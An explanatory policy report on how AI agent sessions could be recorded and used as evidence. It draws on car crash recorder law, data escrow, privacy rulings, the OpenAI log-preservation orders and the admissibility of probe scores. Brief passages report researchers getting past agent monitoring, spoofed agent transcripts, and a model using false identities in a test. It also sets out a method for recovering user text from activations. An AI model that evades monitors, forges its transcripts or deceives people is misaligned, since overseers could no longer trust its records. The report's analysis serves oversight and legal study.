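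Inspectors on site can also test the monitoring itself. In March, METR announced that one of its researchers had spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. This work takes skilled people weeks, so a regulator could not investigate every complaint this way and would have to reserve inspections for severe incidents and a few random checks.

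**Escrow** means a third party holds something until agreed conditions are met. It would help most if a developer refused to cooperate or went out of business. The escrow agent could hold an encrypted transcript, with the key split among the developer, the agent and a regulator so that any two of them could decrypt the transcript.

A simple version uses a straight line. If the key is 7, the developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The three parties receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, whose value at *x* = 0 is the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so a single point reveals nothing about the key. The regulator and the escrow agent could therefore open the transcript without the developer, but neither could do so alone.

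Putting the weights in escrow is harder to justify. A second copy would give thieves another target, and the escrow agent would need suitable chips and the original serving software to run a replay. It would usually be safer to leave the weights with the developer and have inspectors test the replays.

A regulator could use queries for most disputes and send inspectors when the harm is severe, the transcripts look unreliable or a developer's answers fail a check. Holding encrypted transcripts in escrow would be worthwhile mainly for severe incidents, where the developer has the strongest reason to get rid of the evidence. Inspectors would need legal rights to enter and to publish their conclusions. Evaluators placed inside companies under one of the bills in Congress might have the right to enter, but the developer should not be able to withdraw either right.

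## What the record reveals about people

A record of an AI session contains what a person wrote, which may include details of their health, work or legal troubles, while a car's crash record describes only a few seconds of driving. Privacy groups still fought crash recorders, and some of what they feared happened, though the worst of it came through the internet connections that carmakers later added. AI developers can't solve the problem by deleting the text and keeping the activations, because researchers have shown how to recover the exact text from the activations. A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI has also shown that a court can quickly make a temporary log permanent.

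### The campaign against a compulsory recorder

When NHTSA proposed its mandate in December 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, urged the public to object. EPIC's *Automobile Event Data Recorders (Black Boxes) and Privacy* lists its reasons: many drivers did not know their cars had recorders, only 13 states had laws on the data, and insurers and police could obtain it. EPIC also objected that nothing limited how many data elements NHTSA might require in future or what third parties could do with them. EPIC and a coalition of consumer and civil rights groups asked NHTSA to restrict the data, assess the effect on privacy and set security standards.

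EPIC overstated the length of the recording, giving it as 30 seconds when Part 563 required five. Its stronger argument was that it expected recorder data to be put to other uses, as phone location data had been. US rules had made mobile phones locatable so that emergency services could find callers, but the rules did not restrict other uses of the location data. App developers, phone companies and police soon began using it for other purposes.

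Drivers would also have had no way to opt out. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2013 House bill, which did not become law, that would have banned the sale of new cars after 2015 unless owners could control the recording. An off switch would have protected privacy, but a driver who planned to speed could also have used it to avoid being recorded.

NHTSA most recently addressed such worries in its 2026 rule. Part 563 does not require a recorder to save anything that identifies a person, though that offers little protection once someone has the wrecked car. The recorder also keeps overwriting its data unless a crash meets the trigger, so an ordinary journey leaves no data for anyone to demand.

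### Which fears came true

Car crash recorders now store more data than they used to, but even the new 20-second recording doesn't show where someone lives or whom they visit. Police and prosecutors have used data from these recorders against drivers.

The fear about insurers came true on a much larger scale through connected cars, which send data to the manufacturer over a mobile network. EPIC had also warned that these cars could report their location, the driver's phone use and the choice of radio station. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors had collected precise locations from millions of vehicles, as often as every three seconds, and had sold location and driving data without proper consent. Some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set premiums. GM agreed to a five-year ban on giving such data to those agencies.

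None of this required a crash recorder. The Driver Privacy Act covers only data that the recorder retains, so it did not help these drivers.

An AI law could leave a similar gap if it protected only the records it required. Developers already keep conversations for their own purposes. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI has no general legal duty to record conversations. Limits on who may read a conversation should therefore apply to every copy the developer holds.

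### When police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. State courts have disagreed about whether downloading data from a car's recorder counts as a search.

In *People v. Diaz* (2013), the California Court of Appeal held that police did not need a warrant to download data from a drunk driver's car recorder. The driver had killed an 18-year-old in another car. More than a year later, police downloaded the data, which showed that she had been driving at 84 mph five seconds before the impact, where the limit was 50. The judges reasoned that anyone with a radar gun could have measured her speed, and that anyone behind her could have seen her brake lights. They also treated the car as the instrument of the crime, which police may examine. The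 other evidence was so strong that they would have upheld the conviction even if the download had been illegal.

A Florida court disagreed four years later. Police had downloaded the data from a car's recorder 12 days after a crash that killed a passenger. They then applied for a warrant, which a judge refused because they had already done the search. Judge Gross (2017), in *State of Florida v. Charles Wiley Worsham, Jr*, wrote for a two-to-one majority that the driver could reasonably expect the data to be private. The recorder had saved steering, seat belt use and the car's rate of turn, not all of which a bystander could observe. Extracting and interpreting the data also took costly equipment and a trained specialist. The majority compared the recorder to a mobile phone, which police generally need a warrant to search, but accepted that a recorder holds less data and nothing as personal.

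The dissenting judge, Forst, rejected that comparison because the driver had not entered the data, had set no password and probably didn't know the recorder existed. Forst seems right that the data reveal little, but a driver's ignorance is a poor reason to deny protection, because it would reward makers for hiding the device. The majority's point about difficulty is also weak, because drivers would lose some of their protection if reading tools became cheap, even though the data had not changed.

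Georgia's highest court ruled on a search of a car's data recorder without deciding how much privacy drivers can expect. After a crash killed two people in 2014, officers at first thought the other driver had caused it by pulling out. According to Justice Blackwell's opinion in *Mobley v. State*, an investigator then entered Victor Mobley's car, connected a reader and found that he had been driving at nearly 100 mph. Police obtained a warrant the next day to remove the recorder but took no more data from it. The court held in 2019 that the download was a search regardless of what privacy Mobley could expect, and that no exception excused the missing warrant, according to Proskauer's *Warrantless Retrieval of Electronic Automobile Data Held to Be Unreasonable Search* (2019). It reversed the decision upholding his conviction.

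A Columbia Law Review note, *Automobile Event Data Recorders, and the Future of the Fourth Amendment*, counted six appellate opinions by October 2019 on whether downloading a car's recorder data is a search. Two found no search, but Georgia's highest court had just reversed one of them, leaving only *Diaz*. The other four applied the Fourth Amendment, though one of them, from New York, still let police download the data without a warrant.

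*Diaz* would give police little help with an AI log, which consists largely of communication. The trial judge in that case had said of recorders, "One cannot record communication of any kind on them." But *Mobley* doesn't apply directly either, because it relied on police entering the driver's car, and an AI log is on the developer's server. The closest precedent is probably *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a customer's location history from a phone company. Conversations with a model seem at least as private. A recording law could settle the question by requiring a warrant for their content.

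### The truck log that US law does require

Congress dropped compulsory car recorders from its 2012 transport law, but the same law ordered electronic logs for commercial trucks. Most long-haul drivers have had to use them since December 2017. Regulators use the logs to enforce limits on working time, such as a maximum of 11 hours' driving in a shift. The device connects to the engine and records the driver's identity, the mileage and the hours. It also records the location at least once an hour while the truck is moving, to within about a mile, or about ten miles during personal travel. Trucking companies must keep the logs for six months, and roadside inspectors can read them without a warrant.

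In 2011, after truckers sued, a federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of the rules because the regulator had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. In 2016 the same court upheld the new version against a Fourth Amendment challenge from the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association. The court did not decide whether the log was a search, but said that even if it was, it was reasonable in an already closely regulated industry where drivers could easily falsify paper logs.

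Frontier AI developers would not so easily count as a closely regulated industry, and the Supreme Court has kept the exception for such industries narrow. In 2015, in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, it struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court left in place the hotels' duty to keep the registers. On the same reasoning, a duty to keep AI records would probably survive, but letting officials read them whenever they liked might not.

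The truck log also shows that a compulsory recorder can be limited to what inspectors need. They need a driver's hours, so the device records the location of personal trips less precisely and doesn't record conversation. An AI log can't be as selective if investigators need to replay the session, because they would need the exact text.

### Recovering text from activations

Storing activations instead of text does not keep the text private, even though nobody can read a list of thousands of numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows why. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Doubling a number is injective, but squaring is not, because 2 and −2 both give 4. If a model is injective, each text produces different activations, so the text can in principle be recovered from them.

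The proof covers the usual kind of language model, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. For any two different texts, the distance between the activations they produce varies smoothly with the model's weights. This kind of smoothness means the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. They then show that ordinary training can't move randomly chosen starting weights into the thin set.

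The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real chips round their numbers, so the experiments matter too. The researchers ran 100,000 texts through six models, compared about five billion pairs of activations, and found no matches.

They also built a method for recovering the text.

1. Start with the first token. Run candidate tokens through the model until one produces the stored activation.
2. Add that token to the recovered text.
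3. Try candidates for the next token in the same way, and continue to the end.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token text one token at a time takes at most 20 × 50,000 = 1 million trials. Guessing the whole text at once could take 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>. The method also uses gradients to try likely candidates first. It recovered all 100 test texts exactly from GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, in an average of 28 seconds each.

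The method also worked on larger models, even with weights compressed to four bits. For Llama 3.1 8B, ten tokens took about nine minutes on one chip. At that rate, a 10,000-token session would take over six days, which is too slow to read a whole archive but practical for someone interested in one person.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) objects that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because components such as attention can give the same output for different arbitrary numerical inputs. But the paper also treats them as invertible for real text, so the disagreement is mostly about how to define invertibility.

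The attack needs the model's weights and the activations of every token at one layer. In principle, the last token's activation alone contains enough information to recover the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to do so. A thief who stole a closed model's activations but not its weights could not run this method. The developer could, as could anyone with the power to compel it. Deleting a user's text while keeping the activations therefore protects the user very little.

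The same search might work on much smaller records. An attacker needs about 17 bits of information to identify one token among 128,000, and the activation fingerprints that help to check a replay can take 58 bits (7.25 bytes) per token. Someone with the weights and the matrix that produced the fingerprints could perhaps test candidate tokens against them one at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues did not try this, and rounding differences would make it harder. Developers could easily guard against it by saving a fingerprint for only one token in 50, because the attacker would then have to guess 50 tokens at once. Storing ten probe scores for every token carries a similar risk, so developers should keep one score for the whole session where they can.

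### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Days later the court refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

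OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the order to keep them an overreach that conflicted with the company's commitments to users. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most developers who used OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. OpenAI said it held the saved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

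OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the output of accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named.

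In a second dispute, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work and produce only those. The judges refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

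Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three protections for users that Wang had relied on: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the data. The first weakened in March 2026, when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. If the two sets don't overlap, the total is more than five times the original sample.

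The second protection also caused a dispute. The news organisations say OpenAI redacted so much of the first sample that it was unusable, according to Sizov (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. They also say OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it had used internally to look for infringement. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July they asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing its search tools. In early November the court had still not ruled on summary judgment in the main case, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

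These conversations were used in a copyright dispute, though nobody had collected them for that purpose. EPIC had predicted this kind of later use for car data. A legal duty to keep AI transcripts would give future litigants more records to request.

### Testing safeguards against the OpenAI case

A short buffer reduced the harm but did not prevent it. The chats that OpenAI still holds begin in April 2025, a month before the order, probably because the company had not yet finished deleting them. If it had kept deleted chats for 90 days, the order could have caught about three times as much past data on its first day. A car's recorder has a firmer limit because it has no room for old readings, whereas a judge can order an AI developer to change its deletion settings, which it can do within hours. A statute could prevent such blanket orders by allowing courts to extend retention only for particular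 sessions.

Keeping probe scores without the conversations would have protected what users wrote, but the scores would have been useless to the newspapers unless one happened to measure copied text. Scores alone can still harm users. If a probe wrongly flags a nurse's question about poisons and the developer deletes the text, the account keeps a high score for dangerous requests that the nurse can't disprove. A developer should either keep the text long enough for the user to challenge the score or delete the score too.

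Encryption would stop a thief or a curious employee, but a company that holds the key can decrypt the logs when a court orders it to. Splitting the key among the developer, an escrow agent and a regulator makes casual access harder, though a court could order two of them to cooperate. Only a key held by the user alone would make such orders ineffective, but it would also keep safety investigators from reading the logs.

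The exemptions worked best, because OpenAI had nothing to preserve for customers with zero retention. But the exemptions protected organisations that could negotiate a contract, not ordinary users. In a safety law, they would also leave out many of the agents that send payments or change computer systems, because businesses run those agents. A law could let these customers hold their own transcripts, as a car's owner holds the recorder, while the developer keeps only a hash. The customer could still destroy the transcript, but the hash would show that it had existed and would reveal any alteration.

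### The conflict with data-minimisation law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse if EU or member state law requires it to keep the data, but an American statute or court order doesn't count. This conflict may explain the settlement's exception for European chats, although the order gives no reason for it.

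Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should carry the same legal duties as the text itself. They contrast this with the 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. Even if the commissioner is right, that argument concerns what a model retains from training, while activations from a user's session encode what that user has just written. If a European user asks for erasure, the developer should delete both the text and the activations.

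An EU recording law would give developers a legal basis for keeping the data, but it would have to be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years. It covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to serious crime, and the court rejected it even though it excluded the content of messages. A rule requiring developers to keep every AI conversation for 90 days would hold data for less time, but the data would be far more revealing. The purpose would also differ, because investigators of an AI incident usually want to know what the model did, so it is hard to predict how the court would rule. The EU AI Act already requires records from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, except where data protection law requires something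 else.

Records that begin with a trigger, such as a large payment or an incident report, would be easier to defend because each has a specific reason. For everything else, developers could keep the tool actions, approvals, model version and hash for the full 90 days, and delete the text after 30. Someone who complained in the third month could still find out what the agent had done and who had approved it, but investigators could no longer replay the session to find out why.

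## Recorder data and probe readings in court

US courts began admitting data from car recorders in the early 2000s, once people outside the car companies could read and check them. Probe scores have not reached that stage. A score would be good evidence that a developer's system raised an alarm, weaker evidence that a request was dangerous, and very weak evidence of what a model "intended". Obtaining the evidence may be harder than getting it admitted. In one recent case, Tesla said it did not have crash data, but the data were on its own servers.

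### Two tests for technical evidence

A US judge decides whether a jury may hear technical evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The older test for admitting such evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field.

The Supreme Court set a broader test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Florida appeal decision *Jabari Kemp vs State of Florida* lists the main factors: whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Judges can weigh them differently in each case. Most states now use something like *Daubert*. Illinois still uses *Frye*, as Florida did when its courts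 first considered car recorders.

### The airbag in *Bachman*

In November 1996 Danielle Bachman lost control of a Chevrolet Cavalier she had owned for nine days, collided with an oncoming van and was permanently disabled. She testified that the airbag had gone off for no reason at 35 to 40 mph and knocked her unconscious. Her account was plausible, because GM later recalled her model after receiving about 200 complaints and finding that a blow to the underside could trigger the airbag.

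The recorder data did not fit her account. According to the Illinois Appellate Court's opinion in *Bachman v. General Motors Corporation*, the recorder saved only one event that morning, with a change in velocity of 16.2 mph. The threshold for firing the airbag was 14 mph, and the false deployments that GM investigated involved changes of only one to three mph. An engineer who helped design the recorder testified that an early deployment would have left two records, one for the airbag and one for the collision. The jury found for GM and the other defendants.

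Bachman's lawyers argued that GM kept the recorder's workings secret and that carmakers had no common format. In 2002 the appellate court held that neither point affected general acceptance. Any competent engineer could read the data with a calculator and the documents GM had handed over before trial. The trial judge had also relied on evidence from outside GM. NHTSA staff had co-written a paper using recorder data, the company Vetronix had released a public retrieval tool in mid-2000, and investigators in the US and Canada were using it.

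The recall did not count against the recorder either. In the false deployments, the module measured a small jolt correctly but wrongly treated it as a crash, so its memory held a deployment code even though the car had hit nothing. The code was good evidence of what the airbag controller did, but not of a crash. A log of probe scores would have the same limitation.

### The speed in *Matos*

Just before 1 a.m. on 17 August 2002, Edwin Matos's Pontiac Trans Am hit a car backing out of a driveway in Pembroke Pines, Florida. Two 16-year-old girls died. The speed limit was 30 mph. The Pontiac's recorder showed 114 mph four seconds before the crash and 103 mph within a second of it, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Matos v. State* (2005), which upheld his two manslaughter convictions.

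The prosecution had other evidence of speed. Its expert used conventional crash reconstruction to estimate a minimum of 80 to 98 mph. The speedometer needle had also stopped at 150, which he said could happen only if the car was doing at least 80 when it lost power. The defence expert estimated about 57 mph. If that was right, the recorder's last reading was about 80% too high, but the studies before the court reported errors of a few per cent.

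The court agreed with *Bachman*, the only earlier reported case it could find. It also rejected an argument about calibration based on Florida law, which requires police speed-measuring devices to be of an approved type and to pass a test at least every six months. The court held that this requirement applied to equipment that officers operate, such as the radar guns used for speeding tickets, and not to the manufacturer-installed recorder used in this manslaughter trial.

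Neither case tested the recorder rigorously. Bachman's engineer called the data unreliable but had never tried to interpret them, and he conceded that he could not say the device was inaccurate. Matos's lawyers offered no evidence at the admissibility hearing, and their expert accepted at trial that the recorder was an accurate device, though he thought its data did not match the physical evidence. Later courts mostly reached the same result. In *State v. Shabazz*, a New Jersey court admitted recorder data against a criminal defendant, and ALFA International's *Transportation Law* (2020) says most states allow such data in civil and criminal cases.

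Recorder data helped clear a manufacturer in *Bachman* and convict a driver in *Matos*. They can also support a driver's account. In NHTSA's Toyota inspections, the Lexus recorder showed braking throughout the last five seconds, which was consistent with the driver's report of a runaway car.

### How accurate the recorders were

The two cases relied on different measurements. The key measurement in *Bachman* was the change in velocity during the impact, which the recorder calculates from accelerometer data. In *Matos*, it was the speed before the crash, which comes from the car's speed sensors and can be wrong if the wheels lock or spin. Evidence that one measurement is accurate does little to show that the other is.

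The Florida court cited two studies of pre-crash speed. One found that recorders read about 1 mph too high at low speeds and 2.5 mph too high at high speeds. The other, by NHTSA staff and GM engineers, found them accurate to within 4%. At 114 mph, that is a margin of less than 5 mph, which would have made no difference in Matos's case.

*The Accuracy and Sensitivity of Event Data Recorders in Low-Speed Collisions* (2002) describes 260 staged frontal collisions using two vehicles with GM recorders. All involved speed changes below 11 km/h, and the recorders underestimated the change in every vehicle test. The researchers also removed the recorders and tested them on a sled with many different crash patterns. A court can handle a consistent underestimate fairly easily by treating the reading as a minimum. But although the 260 collisions show how consistently those two recorders behaved, two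 vehicles are too few to show how much recorders vary from car to car.

A recorder can also fail by losing power. Bachman's could save 300 milliseconds of crash data but saved only 160 to 170, probably because the collision cut the power. The gap did not help her case, because the recorder would already have saved any earlier deployment, and even the shortened record showed a speed change above the firing threshold. The same gap could have been decisive in a case that depended on the second half of the impact.

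### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. He and her family sued Tesla.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a fatal crash wanted the data that would show what Tesla's Autopilot had done, but Tesla said it did not have them. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who found the data on a chip from the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

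Electrek (2025), which accuses Tesla of deliberate deception, reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had uploaded a "collision snapshot" of video, recorder data and messages between its components, received an acknowledgement, and deleted its own copy. The hacker could see both the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the upload, according to reporting quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025). The acknowledgement proves that Tesla's server received the data, but not that the employees who answered the requests knew it was there.

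In August 2025 the jury awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages and $43 million in compensation, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which also opposes the verdict, lists the appeal as pending.

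The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla because part of the evidence was still in the wreck. Someone harmed by an AI agent would have no chip to examine. If the developer said it had no transcript, that person would need outside evidence that one existed, such as a hash deposited with another organization when the session ended.

### Penalties for losing or withholding evidence

Federal courts treat withheld evidence and lost evidence differently. If a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge treat disputed facts as proved, bar the party from using certain evidence or, in serious cases, decide the case against it. In what seems to be another suit against Tesla, a judge found that the company had violated a 2023 order to produce documents about real driving situations. According to Electrek, its lawyer had said that Tesla had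 already produced everything.

The rule on lost electronic data, Rule 37(e), is narrower. It applies only if a party lost data it should have kept for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable, require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data and was not just careless.

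An AI developer could therefore delete transcripts on a routine schedule without breaking Rule 37(e), as long as it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. If activations are lost but the developer still has the full transcript and the old model, a court might decide that running the transcript through the model again can replace them. If the developer has deleted the model, the activations can't be replaced, and the dispute would be about whether it should have foreseen the need to keep the model.

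A statutory recording duty would not automatically fix this. Under the official note to the 2015 version of Rule 37(e), a separate legal duty to keep information does not necessarily create a duty to keep it for litigation. Congress would need to attach a penalty to the recording duty itself. It could, for example, let jurors assume that a missing record was unfavourable unless the developer could explain the loss. That would be tougher than the present rule, so it should probably apply only to records that the law clearly requires.

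### Applying the tests to a probe

The table compares a car recorder with the two kinds of probe on the most relevant *Daubert* factors and on whether the other side can repeat the measurement.

| | Car recorder | Misuse probe | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Crash tests with separate instruments | Mostly the developer's own test sets | Mostly staged examples |
| Error rate | A few per cent for pre-crash speed in the studies cited in *Matos* | Varies greatly with the type of conversation | Unknown for ordinary use |
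| Standards | Part 563, but only after *Bachman* and *Matos* | None in common | None in common |
| Acceptance | Wide use by crash investigators | Used by Google and Anthropic | Disputed |
| Repeating the reading | Public tool and the original device | Needs the developer's model and probe | Needs the developer's model and probe |

Courts admitted recorder data before any federal standard existed, so the lack of a standard for probes would not necessarily keep a probe score out of evidence. The error rate is a bigger problem, because a single figure can mislead when the rate varies with the type of conversation. The probe Google selected caught about 74% of attacks spread over several turns. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 11.5% of harmless conversations about security.

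Suppose the other evidence puts the chance that a user was planning an attack at 50%. If the right comparison is with ordinary coders, a flag is 73.7 / 0.7, or about 105, times as likely for an attacker as for an innocent user, and the chance rises to 105/106, or about 99%. If the right comparison is with people who discuss security for a living, the ratio is 73.7 / 11.5, or about 6.4, and the chance rises to 6.4/7.4, or 86%. The probe, the score and the conversation are the same in both calculations, so lawyers would have good reason to argue over the comparison group.

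The 50% starting point would be far too high if only the flag had drawn attention to the user, since most flags in ordinary traffic are false.

General acceptance depends on what experts accept a method for. *Matos* quotes an earlier Florida ruling that if scientists consider a procedure unreliable for their own purposes, a court must consider it less reliable too. Anthropic's researchers treat NLA descriptions as leads to check by other means, so an opposing lawyer would only have to quote the researchers to challenge the descriptions as evidence. Misuse probes have a stronger case for general acceptance because developers rely on them every day, although usually to decide which conversations to review further.

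An expert who has the activations and the probe's weights can easily recompute a linear probe's score, because the probe only multiplies and adds. This is much like converting the recorder's data with a calculator in *Bachman*. But recomputing the score checks only the arithmetic. To test whether the score means anything, the other side would need to run new examples through the model and the probe. It might reword the disputed request in several ways, since removing the word "emergency" changed one classification in McKenzie and colleagues' study. A neutral expert could run these tests on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the model's weights.

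### What a score could prove

The score is direct evidence that the system flagged the request, provided that nobody has altered the log. A witness could describe the alarm without claiming that it was right, just as the deployment code in a recalled Cavalier showed that the airbag controller had ordered a deployment. Jurors would also need to know the score at which the system flags a request.

A probe score offered to prove that a request was dangerous works as a kind of expert opinion, so the party offering it has to show that the method is reliable. The score will often add little if the transcript survives, because a chemist or security engineer can read the request and explain what someone could do with the answer, and the other side can cross-examine that person. The score would matter more if the transcript were lost, but then nobody could check whether the probe had made an obvious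 mistake.

**That the company knew.** A flag shows that the company's software produced a warning. It does not show that an employee saw it, and a company whose probe raises thousands of false alarms could fairly say that one more told it very little. A record that a reviewer opened the session would be much stronger evidence. So would 40 flags on one account in a week, especially if the company's own policy called for a review after five. Even without proof of actual knowledge, the flags might help to show that the company should have known. (Developers are well aware that these records could be used against them.)

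Recorder data and probe readings are weakest as evidence that a model "intended" something, partly because it is unclear what "intended" would mean. A model is not a legal person, and in most lawsuits the intent that matters is the user's or the company's. Researchers can test a speed reading against a measured track, but they have no independent way to confirm what a model intended, so they cannot calculate an error rate for intention. They can only measure how well a probe separates examples that people have labelled as deceptive from those labelled as honest.

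A high deception score also has innocent explanations. A model writing a crime novel or reading a phishing email may represent deception without deceiving anyone. Even if the score reflects deception by the model, it doesn't show that the deception caused the harmful action. Changing the transcript and rerunning the model gives better evidence of cause. The model's conduct, such as Mythos 5's use of false identities in the UK institute's test, may be better evidence than either the score or the rerun.

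Jurors could still give a probe score too much weight because it comes from inside the model. Lie detector results also looked like objective physical readings, and the *Frye* court excluded them because experts did not yet agree on what such readings meant. Experts do not yet agree on how to interpret deception probes either. A judge could reasonably admit evidence that a company ignored its deception monitor but bar anyone from presenting the score as proof of a model's motives.

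### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has been considering a rule for AI evidence. Rule 702, the current federal test for experts, clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI tool. It is less clear what happens when someone who doesn't understand the tool gives the court its output. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to such output. An early wording, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of "basic scientific instruments".

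Public comment on the proposed rule ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the need for a new rule was speculative (Williams, 2026, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts already face the problem, especially in criminal cases (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

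The committee revised the text in May 2026 but did not seek another round of comment. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence". It would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would also have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. In June the committee above it also declined to act, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

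The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needed the rule, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The delay matters less for probes because anyone who offers a probe score as proof of danger will probably bring an expert, whose testimony Rule 702 already governs. State courts would keep their own rules either way.

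The draft's explanatory note is useful even if the rule never takes effect. It suggests that judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but good validation studies can overcome the problem. Probes will need that exception because the formula for a linear probe, though easy to follow, doesn't explain why a particular set of weights picks out dangerous requests.

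A second draft rule, 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence. A party claiming that an item is an AI fake would first have to offer some evidence, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. The committee had deepfakes in mind, but the rule could also apply to an agent's transcript. METR found spoofed transcripts in its investigation at OpenAI, so a defendant might have good grounds to challenge a log that an agent could have edited. The party offering the log could respond with network records.

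### Making a reading usable in court

A standard for probe scores should start with tests by someone other than the developer, on conversations like those likely to end up in court. The tests need to be large. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the chance that it passes 300 of them without a false alarm is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Passing all 300 is therefore reasonable evidence that the false positive rate is below 1%. To support a claim of 0.01%, the evaluator would need about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Claims about the rate for nurses, security engineers or fiction writers would each need a separate sample.

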